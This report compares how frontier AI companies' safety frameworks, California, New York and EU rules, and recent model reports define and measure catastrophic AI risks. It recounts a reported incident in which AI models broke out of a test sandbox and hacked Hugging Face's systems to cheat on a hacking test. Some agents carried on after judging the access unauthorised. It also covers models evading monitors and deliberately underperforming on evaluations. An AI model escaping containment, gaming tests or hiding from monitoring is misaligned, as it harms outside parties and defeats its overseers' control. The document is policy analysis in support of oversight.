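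Other passages in OpenAI's framework allow for broader safeguards against misalignment. At every threshold, OpenAI considers safeguards against malicious users and against misaligned models separately, and its examples of the latter are meant for all the Tracked Categories. It also wants its approach to Critical models to withstand misalignment. But these passages let OpenAI decide when a model that reaches a biology or self-improvement threshold needs safeguards against misalignment. The complaint is therefore accurate about what OpenAI has explicitly promised, but too strong about what it might do.

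The gap matters most for self-improvement. A model rated High in this category would be doing much of OpenAI's own research, with access to the systems used to develop its successors, yet the only safeguards OpenAI explicitly requires are security controls. The commentary tentatively favours also requiring safeguards against misalignment for internal use at this level. The other two companies' policies support that view. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for high-risk internal use at its research thresholds. Anthropic recommends making a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

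The safeguards OpenAI does require have a weakness too. It lists five claims that could show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- the model cannot act on its own;
- it has good values;
- it follows instructions reliably;
- people and AI monitors would catch it;
- the system around it gives it no way to do damage.

OpenAI needs to establish only "one or more" of these claims for each route to harm. The author worries most about the claims about the model's values and instructions, because OpenAI proposes to support them with behavioural tests and the record of past models. Claims about monitoring or restricted access are safer to rely on because they don't depend on the model's good intentions, provided that someone tests them rigorously.

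### Three places for misalignment

Misalignment merits a separate domain if it can cause severe harm by a route that no other domain covers, if a company can define a threshold for it, and if it needs different safeguards. The first condition holds because a model needs no skill with weapons, and little with hacking, to quietly bias the evidence on its successor's safety. The third also holds, because checking users' identities does nothing to stop a model that acts on its own inside the company.

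The premise about thresholds is the weak one. OpenAI thought the threat models were immature, and Google DeepMind described its own levels as illustrative for seven months. The current TCL shows one way around this problem. A model crosses the threshold if the company can't rule out the danger, so weak tests count against the company. The drawback is that careful companies will cross such a threshold early and often, so the response has to be one they can sustain.

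Treating misalignment as **a factor inside every domain** is closest to OpenAI's approach. The argument for it is that a misaligned model could do little damage without dangerous abilities, and the framework already tracks the worst of these. This holds for a model that attacks a power grid, but not for sabotage of AI research, which requires access and trust more than any tracked skill. OpenAI partly concedes this, since it defines autonomous replication as severe harm that a model could cause without the tracked capabilities.

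The approach also relies on the company to include misalignment in every entry, and OpenAI named it in one of three. The approach's main advantage is that it fits the way safety cases work. A company that argues its biology filters are safe has to consider whether the model might weaken them, whereas a separate chapter on misalignment might let the biologists assume that someone else had dealt with it.

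One argument for treating misalignment as part of automated AI research is that a misaligned system could do the most lasting harm inside the company's own laboratory. Another is that logs of AI activity, restricted access and code review help protect against both dangers. Both arguments are good for the next few years, but Anthropic expects the danger to reach governments, which limits them.

The merger works only if models don't become dangerous in this way before they become excellent researchers. Google DeepMind itself doubts this, because it placed the stealth level below the research levels. Anthropic's approach from 2024 to 2026 had the same timing problem, since it required the written case on misalignment only when a model could do the work of a junior researcher.

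### The Hugging Face incident

The three placements can be tested on a real incident. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models left a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did this to cheat on the test. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, also took part.

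On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". On 26 August, it described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks and called the event a "warning shot" that showed the possibility of losing control. Both labels are right, because the models used a cyber ability and nobody had asked them to use it on a real company.

| Framework | Entry that fits best | Why it would not have protected the test |
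|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 | Cybersecurity, High | Safeguards against misalignment begin at large-scale internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Stealth and situational awareness | Safeguards cover external release and high-risk internal use, not development |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Nobody relied on the models, and the harm was far from a global catastrophe |

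OpenAI mentions misalignment in its cybersecurity entry, but it is hard to call a test large-scale deployment when no employee was using the models for work. The security controls for High models applied during development, though OpenAI designed them for human adversaries inside and outside the company. Among the Research Categories, long-range autonomy fits very well because OpenAI's definition includes a cyber attack that no person directs. Autonomous replication does not fit because the models relied on hacking.

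Google DeepMind's TCL handles the case better than its 2025 definition of deceptive alignment would have. The word "purposefully" in that definition might have excluded these models, which were trying to get a test answer and did not appear to be trying to undermine human control for its own sake. The TCL is based on ability, so it avoids the question of purpose. But Google DeepMind requires the safeguards only for external release and high-risk internal use, and it defines internal deployment as release to its own employees. The safeguards therefore probably would not be required for a model being tested.

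Anthropic's row fits the models' behaviour but not the setting, because the models took extensive access that they had not been given. Anthropic would still have to discuss such an event in a Risk Report if it was relevant to the risk from the models the report covers. Such events can affect its ratings, as incidents in its own cybersecurity tests affected its rating of misalignment risk.

The incident most weakens the case for merging misalignment with AI research. The models were taking a hacking test, so a threshold for research ability was irrelevant to the danger. The case for treating misalignment as a factor within each domain is stronger, because OpenAI had put it in the right entry. However, the rule took effect too late. A separate domain for misalignment would have worked no better unless its safeguards also covered testing.

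All three frameworks share this timing problem, and one of OpenAI's procedures makes it worse. To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might make the model behave the same way. This is sensible for measuring misuse, but it means OpenAI does its riskiest testing with some of its usual protections off, before it knows whether the model needs more of them.

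The incident also counts against OpenAI's rule that one good claim can be enough. OpenAI relied mainly on containment during the test. It had checked the test environment beforehand and judged it sound, but its monitors for the models' written reasoning did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that its improved monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face, but the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. An internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

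Tendencies also varied within the incident. Some agents recognised that the activity was wrong and withdrew, while others noted that it was probably unauthorised and carried on. A company that had watched only the agents that withdrew would have been reassured about the model. Ability and access are therefore better guides to when protections should start, though companies should be able to tighten them sooner if they find evidence of bad tendencies. Evidence of good tendencies is a poorer reason to relax protections, which is the weak point in Google DeepMind's current rule.

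The best arrangement is probably a separate entry with a low threshold of this kind, plus a duty to consider misalignment in every other domain's safety case. The entry should apply from the first time a capable model runs with tools, including in tests. OpenAI's new monitoring rule already covers many such tests, but it is not part of the Preparedness Framework. The need extends beyond OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

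## Categories set by law and the companies' compliance frameworks

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules that list severe AI risks, and these lists differ from the companies' own. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document to comply with the law. OpenAI's has three tiers for loss of control, a risk for which its Preparedness Framework has no threshold.

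### California's definition

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. The archive of AI laws AGORA reproduces its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "catastrophic risk" under the law has two parts, a level of harm and a kind of conduct. The harm is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The risk that a model will materially contribute to this harm must be "foreseeable and material". In the incident, the model must also be doing one of three things:

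- "providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition sets a level of harm far below the companies' own thresholds, but its conditions on conduct are narrow. It leaves out harmful manipulation unless the manipulation amounts to a crime, such as theft by deception. It also leaves out automated AI research, as one would expect of a definition built around a single incident.

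Lawmakers also excluded information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This works like the companies' baselines for uplift, except that it changes over time, so a dangerous recipe is excluded once someone posts it online. The exclusion covers only information, so it probably doesn't apply when a model helps a user work out why an experiment failed.

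SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, and then comply with it. The law sets the level of harm but lets companies choose the thresholds. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

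### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition, including the figures and the three kinds of conduct. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the bill with California's law or veto it. The compromise adopted much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

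The remaining differences between the New York and California laws concern enforcement more than categories. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each required topic, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new New York office must also report every year from 2028 and recommend any updates to the law. California requires yearly advice on which models and developers its law should cover, but not on whether the law's definition of catastrophic risk is still right.

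Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how narrow this term is. The models evaded their developer's control, but most kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deception.

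Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). It takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The European Union's list is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission names Anthropic and Google among the signatories. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four "specified" risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

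Developers must also look for other systemic risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they must consider public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Examples of these risks include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. This duty addresses a weakness of the companies' lists, which set no thresholds for dangers they leave out.

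The Code has no equivalent of California's 50-person threshold. A developer decides whether each risk is acceptable and adds safeguards until it is. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says this will often require methods that are "at least the state of the art". The European list is broader than California's but leaves more to the developer's judgement.

### A second list at Anthropic and OpenAI

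Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to these categories. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements.

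Anthropic included radiological and nuclear threats in its compliance framework in December and dropped them from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. It may have thought that listing these threats in one document was enough, though it has not given this as a reason.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both California's law and the EU Code. It says there that its Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". But for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 of the new framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Tier 1 describes weaker help, which has had no level in the Preparedness Framework since OpenAI removed Low and Medium.

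The compliance document gives little detail on some other risks. It places radiological and nuclear weapons under CBRN, but no tier mentions them. Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

Loss of control is the one category where the compliance document goes further than the voluntary one. A model reaches Tier 2 if it works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when its written reasoning is monitored. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI still calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement.

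Crossing a tier in OpenAI's compliance document has weaker consequences than crossing a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the compliance document has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's halt on developing Critical models. OpenAI names the compliance document as its framework under SB 53, so the law's penalty for a company that breaks its own framework probably applies to that document and not to the halt. The attorney general, and no one else, could still seek a penalty if OpenAI made materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but not if it openly dropped a voluntary promise.

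Google does not appear to have published a counterpart to the other two companies' compliance documents, so it probably uses the Frontier Safety Framework's list of risks for legal compliance too. That would make sense, since the framework's domains already cover the EU's four specified risks.

### How the lists map onto each other

In the table, an asterisk marks a risk that a company covers in its compliance list but nowhere in its voluntary one.

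| Risk, and the rules that name it | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Google DeepMind, one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons (California, New York, EU) | Two thresholds | Covered | Tracked Category | Tiers | TCL and CCL |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons (California, New York, EU) | None | Covered* | Research Category | Heading only | TCL and CCL |
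| Cyber attacks (EU; California and New York if no person supervises) | None | Covered* | Tracked Category | Tiers | CCL |
| Violent crime, extortion or theft by an unsupervised model (California, New York) | None | Not named | None | Part of loss of control* | None |
| Loss of control (California, New York, EU) | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Covered, with sabotage | Research Categories | Tiers, mostly exploratory | TCL |
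| Harmful manipulation (EU) | None | Covered* | None | Heading only* | Exploratory CCL |
| Automated AI research (no separate legal category) | Threshold | Not named | Tracked Category | Part of loss of control | Two CCLs |

Anthropic's two lists differ the most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy omits three of the risks that Anthropic assesses for regulators. Conversely, all three companies voluntarily track automated AI research (last row), although none of these rules gives it a separate category.

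### An explosion at a chemical plant

A hypothetical attack shows how much the levels of harm differ. A criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from a chemical company, then leaves it to work alone. The agent breaks into a plant's control system and causes an explosion that kills 12 people, seriously injures 45 and does $600 million in damage.

The attack meets California's definition, because it harmed 57 people (12 + 45), more than the required 50, and nobody was supervising the agent. It falls far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 deaths or grave injuries, 57 is less than 3% of that, and $600 million is 0.3% of $200 billion.

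OpenAI's compliance document gives "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" as examples of severe harm, leaving out the serious injuries that also count under California's law. The attack's twelve deaths and $600 million fall short of both figures. Because they are only examples, the document could still cover the attack, but it summarises the law too narrowly.

The gap matters less than it appears from these numbers, because OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on how much damage one attack causes. A model that can break into a reasonably well-defended plant unaided would probably be High on the voluntary list and Tier 2 on the compliance list. But if a plant were easy to attack, perhaps because it had never changed a factory-set password, a much weaker model could cause the same explosion without reaching either threshold.

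Of Anthropic's frameworks, only the compliance framework has a category for the attack. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires harm at "severe scale", which the company has not defined. If 57 casualties are too few to count as severe, none of its thresholds applies, because it has no lower tier for cyber. Using one list for both purposes is simpler, but a risk that is catastrophic under Californian law could fall below every threshold.

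If the criminal had approved each of the agent's steps, the same explosion would probably not meet California's definition, because a person supervised the attack. OpenAI's compliance category would still apply, since it includes models that make attacks easier for malicious people. Lawmakers seem to have worried mainly about AI acting alone, whereas the companies' cyber categories also cover AI that criminals use as a tool.

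SB 53 could also cover the hypothetical fraud that took 50 billion dollars from ten million people, which would not have held back a model's release under any of the three voluntary frameworks. The losses are fifty times the law's threshold, and the law lists theft by deception. But it might not apply if the criminals supervised their agents, or if a court did not treat ten million small thefts as a single incident.

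Even when an event fits the definition, SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The developer would have to report the explosion, and the state could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own framework. The law sets no capability level at which a developer must withhold a model.

### Convergence or a parallel vocabulary

The compliance lists are the best evidence so far that the companies' categories could converge. In their current voluntary frameworks, the three companies have no heading in common and share thresholds for only two hazards. In their compliance documents, Anthropic and OpenAI now both cover the EU's four specified risks, under nearly the same names. Anthropic added harmful manipulation, which California's law does not require, and this suggests that the EU Code is responsible for much of the overlap.

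The American laws follow the same pattern. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* concluded that, with the amendments, California and New York would "have largely converged" on a regulatory framework. The EU's Code may also have influenced Google DeepMind's voluntary list. The company added its manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the EU published the Code, though it credited its own research.

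The other view is that the law has created a separate set of categories, while the companies' voluntary lists develop independently. Anthropic removed two kinds of weapon from its voluntary list after its compliance list included them, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has added manipulation to its voluntary framework. Anthropic has also proposed a third list, for future legislation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, this list includes the research category that California left out, but not the manipulation category that the EU requires.

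The second view is closer to the facts in 2026. The companies do share headings, but OpenAI's entry on manipulation shows that a company can adopt a heading without setting a threshold. The laws are unlikely to change this soon, because lawmakers deliberately left thresholds to the companies. The American Enterprise Institute's report defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write a test score into a statute, but the approach also allows two companies to obey the same law with very different thresholds.

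Companies also have an incentive to keep the lists separate. A company can be penalised for breaking its compliance framework, so it is safer to promise little there and put more ambitious promises in a document it can freely change. This separation may have a benefit, since companies might promise less overall if every promise were enforceable. But the argument works only where the voluntary list is stricter, and Anthropic's voluntary list is not stricter on cyber attacks.

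The pressure towards a common list could also weaken. Federal law can override SB 53 and might define the risks differently. In its June proposals, Anthropic argued that Congress should not override state law unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes. A US federal law would not change the EU's list, which may therefore influence the companies for longer.

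OpenAI's planned replacement for the Preparedness Framework will be an early test of both views. If OpenAI adds the loss-of-control tiers to the voluntary framework and attaches safeguards to them, that would be a case of a legal category shaping a company's own rules. If it leaves them in the compliance document, its two lists will still differ on a danger that its own models have already demonstrated.

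## Whether the companies' model reports can be compared by domain

Readers who want to know which company's model is most dangerous in a domain are likely to look for the highest level in the newest model reports. In November, this would have made OpenAI's model seem more dangerous than Anthropic's. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for AI self-improvement, and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Eight days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research.

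The reading depends on five premises:

1. The domain names mean the same thing in each report.
2. The thresholds sit at the same height.
3. The tests measure the same thing.
4. The tested versions are alike, with safeguards on or off in each case and testers who tried equally hard.
5. The verdict words mean the same.

Any of these can fail even if every company reports honestly.

### Three flagship reports side by side

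Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic's capability findings apply to both. Google's newest Gemini 4 model with a full safety report appears to be Argon. Google released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach on the 13th. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. A comparison based on Argon therefore probably understates what Google's models can now do in cyber attacks.

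Entries with a date in brackets come from older reports. Where the table shows only that Google assessed Argon against a level, it doesn't show whether Argon reached that level.

| Domain | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: reached (version 5.1, September 2026). Novel weapons: not reached | High | Reported as CBRN; assessed against the TCL and CCL |
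| Cyber attacks | Reported, but no level exists | Critical | Assessed against the CCL. Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) reached only the alert threshold |
| Automated AI research | Not reached | High | "No significant end-to-end acceleration" |
| Misalignment | Risk rated low | Tests of deception reported, but no level exists | Reported under loss of control; assessed against the TCL |
| Harmful manipulation | One test of influence campaigns, but no level exists | Not a Tracked Category | Assessed against the exploratory CCL |

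GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released with Astra, has the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology but is below High for self-improvement.

The second table gives examples of the tests behind these verdicts and what each company compared its results with. In a few rows, the company used the baseline from its own threshold.

| Domain | Model | Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mythos 5.2 | Expert teams plan stand-in projects with the model's help | No plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model |
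| Biology | GPT-6.2 Astra | Separate sets of tests for High and Critical, plus exploratory ones | Enough for High | The tools of 2021 |
| CBRN | Gemini 4 Argon | Fixed question sets and outside testing, among others | Verdict left open | A world without generative AI |
| Cyber | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Several hacking tests | Anthropic's strongest model so far | Earlier Claude models |
| Cyber | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Building exploits for 20 recent flaws | Far better than GPT-5.6 Sol | An earlier OpenAI model |
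| Cyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | Tests for the cyber alert threshold | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | An earlier Google model |
| AI research | Mythos 5.2 | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | About 1.9 times as fast, perhaps up to 3 | Anthropic's pace in 2024 and 2025 |
| AI research | GPT-6.2 Astra | A set of tests for High | High; Sol fell short | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| AI research | Gemini 4 Argon | A review of Google's AI research as a whole | Parts automated, with people still involved | Historical rates of progress |

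The last column shows that few of these evaluations compare models with people. In the cyber rows, each company compares its new model with its own older ones. This shows how fast each company is progressing, but not how far apart the companies are, because nobody knows how far apart their older models were.

Anthropic's biology exercise has the clearest human baseline, and Mowshowitz quotes its figures from the system card. Teams worked on one scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare earths. Graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the teams about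 seven and a half times as fast.

That is a large effect, but the plans were of doubtful value, since none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The baseline is also uncertain, because the graders had to guess how long each finished plan would have taken to produce without help. A company that used a control group instead could get a quite different figure for the same model.

### Names that need a map

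The frameworks use different domain names, and the model reports add more. Anthropic's cards refer to the thresholds for known and novel weapons as CB-1 and CB-2, and to automated research as "Autonomy threat model 2". Google assesses Argon's research ability and capacity for stealth in a chapter called "Loss of control", although its framework calls that domain machine learning research and misalignment. Searching each report for "misalignment" would therefore miss some of what Google assessed.

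A careful reader can match the companies' category names once and reuse that mapping for biological weapons and automated research, which all three companies track. The mapping fails where a company has no matching category, and cyber is the worst case. Anthropic declares no cyber level for Mythos 5.2 because it has no cyber threshold. In a summary table, that gap can easily look like a finding of low danger, and only the details of the model's card would correct the impression.

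Chapter length is no guide either. In the Argon report, the assessment against the manipulation threshold takes about eleven pages and the one against the cyber threshold about two. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, so it may have needed more room to explain its tests. Anthropic's closest equivalent for Mythos 5.2 is one part of a chapter on the safety of AI agents.

### Which side of which line

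OpenAI said that Astra had reached a research threshold and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not, but Anthropic's threshold is far higher, so these verdicts don't show which model is more capable at research. If research ability ran from 0 to 100, with OpenAI's High threshold at 40 and Anthropic's threshold at 80, the verdicts would fit Astra at 75 and Mythos at 45, or the reverse.

A model that falls below the lower of two thresholds also falls below the higher one. Any system that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff could surely do the work of a good assistant, which is the level OpenAI calls High. A model below High, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, is therefore very unlikely to be able to replace those researchers. The verdicts don't allow a similar inference for Astra, which is above OpenAI's threshold, or for Mythos, which is below Anthropic's.

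The thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons are much closer together, so the results are roughly comparable. Both companies think their flagship can significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The comparison doesn't show which model helps more, because a threshold only separates models that reach it from those that don't. Both companies also have a higher threshold in this domain, and neither has declared that its flagship reached it.

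In automated research, the findings on pace are a better basis for comparison than the verdicts. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before, while Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own research. If both are right, AI had sped up research noticeably more at Anthropic than at Google by October. But METR is an outside evaluator, whereas Google was judging itself, and Google may not count anything below a doubling as "significant". Critics have long objected that such words leave too much room for interpretation. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard by a campaigning non-profit, urges OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable.

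### Tests of different things

For GPT-6.2, OpenAI used some biology tests that have no counterpart in Anthropic's exercise. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the descriptions of three, all of which OpenAI calls exploratory:

- Bio-Probe: the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench: the model invents new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately.
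- A test by Sequitur Research: the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, then designs checks on its own work.

In all three, the model works alone, whereas in Anthropic's exercise it helps a team of experts. The tests follow from the thresholds. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by doing everything itself, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is about what a well-funded team can do. A model could do very well on one kind of test and poorly on the other. Mythos 5.2 was strong at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but Anthropic found that it misjudged how novel its ideas were and which technical details mattered. An expert team can correct such errors, but a model working alone can do so only if it notices them.

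Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, from November 2025, took another approach to cyber risk, concentrating on how much the model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks. OpenAI's cyber tests measure whether a model can break into particular software at all. A model that made ordinary attacks very cheap but never found a new flaw would look dangerous under Google's approach and unremarkable under OpenAI's.

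Two companies' tests could measure the same quantity in different ways, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do. But to convert between their results, somebody would have to run both tests on the same model, and many of the tests are private.

Small tests also make models harder to compare. If each of the 21 results in Bio-Probe gave one yes-or-no prediction and a model got 15 right, it would score 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 86%, so two models could swap ranks by chance.

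The results also don't determine the verdict. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic gathers data and then decides by "vibes", which he thinks produces good decisions most of the time. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not count as reaching the threshold for novel weapons, but asks what kind of number would have counted as reaching it. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi considers a system card serious if an outsider can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, two cards with the same results could contain different verdicts, and outsiders couldn't tell why.

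### What exactly the testers tested

A score depends on both the model and the test set-up, including which safeguards are on, how much computing power the model uses per answer and how many attempts it gets.

The companies seem to handle safeguards in fairly similar ways when they measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. Anthropic ran its biology exercise with Mythos, the less restricted form. A test of Fable would partly have measured the weaker model that takes over some risky queries. Google's published cyber scores for Carbon, including 88.2% on the benchmark SEC-bench Pro, also come from a model without its guardrails, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026).

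In the August system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI explained that it ran all its tests of how well the models refuse harmful requests at the lowest reasoning settings, because those settings cover the vast majority of use. If another company ran the same tests with its model thinking for longer, the two refusal rates could differ for that reason alone.

The effort testers put into getting a model's best performance can affect its score more than anything else. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. It thought the effect was probably small, but allowing several attempts at a difficult task can raise scores a lot. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about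 20. With ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it solves about 89. Two companies could publish scores of 20% and 89% for equally capable models. Even a large gap may come from the number of attempts, so readers need to know that number before comparing the scores.

The software used with a model also affects its results. Teams in Anthropic's biology exercise reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to its products and tools. The same model might have scored higher with better software.

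Comparison is also harder if models can recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, because a low score could then reflect either low ability or deliberate underperformance. Google examines this possibility in its CBRN assessment of Argon. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Readers would need to know how well each company had ruled out deliberate underperformance.

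Even one company's scores can stop being comparable when its tests change. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra system card saying that it had updated some of its alignment tests and that an appendix now gave Astra's results on the new versions. OpenAI handled this well by keeping both sets of results, but a reader who compared Astra's old score with its successor's new one would still be comparing results from two different tests.

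### Six verdicts that look alike

The companies use several expressions for a model that is near or above a threshold, and summaries often reduce all of them to "reached".

| Verdict | Example | What the company believes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cyber, September 2026 | The model has the ability |
| Treated as reached from caution | GPT-5, High for biology, 2025 | The model may have the ability, and waiting for proof would be unwise |
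| Cannot rule out | Astra, Critical for cyber, 7 August 2026 | Early results point towards the ability, and more tests will follow |
| Early warning reached | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber, early 2026 | The model passed a line that the company set below the real one |
| Not reached | Mythos 5.2, automated research, November 2026 | The model probably lacks the ability |
| Risk is low | Mythos 5.2, misalignment, November 2026 | Serious harm is unlikely, given both the model and its safeguards |

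In a passage about GPT-5 that ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen "a precautionary approach". Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic was still treating the model as above the threshold for known weapons in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By September, it judged that the 5.1 models had actually reached that threshold. Anthropic kept its protections in place throughout, so the change in its view of the evidence shows only in the wording.

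OpenAI drew this distinction but has not always kept it clear. Its August card for GPT-5.6 Sol said it was "treating" the model as High for cybersecurity, while its 7 August post on Astra described Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". The post's wording suggests that OpenAI had proof, whereas the card's wording leaves that open.

An early warning is easier to interpret because Google defines the term. ConductAtlas' copy of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card shows that the model had "reached the alert threshold" for cyber, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the uplift that the Critical Capability Level requires. Google deliberately sets the alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level, so several generations of models can fall between the two. Each repeated warning is less informative, because readers learn only that the latest model is still between the two levels.

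"Risk is low" is a verdict about what is likely to happen, whereas the other five are about what a model can do. A company could lower the risk by improving its monitoring without changing the model. Nobody can therefore rank Mythos 5.2 on misalignment against Argon, which Google assesses for the abilities of stealth and situational awareness. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating of "low", but he disputes Anthropic's verdict on automated research, based on METR's estimate.

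Suppose four companies each have a model that, on the evidence, has a 30% chance of having the capability a threshold describes. One company says it cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, and another treats its model as having reached it. A third reports that its model has passed the alert threshold but not the threshold itself, and the last concludes, with some uncertainty, that its model has not reached the threshold. A table of the four verdicts would show one model above the threshold, one in doubt and two below it.

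A model that a company treats as High gets the same safeguards as one that has proved to be High, so the two verdicts belong together when comparing how well companies protect their models. Grouping them is misleading when comparing how capable the models are, because a cautious company will apply the label earlier. Ranking companies by their declared levels would then make the careful ones look as if they had built the most dangerous models.

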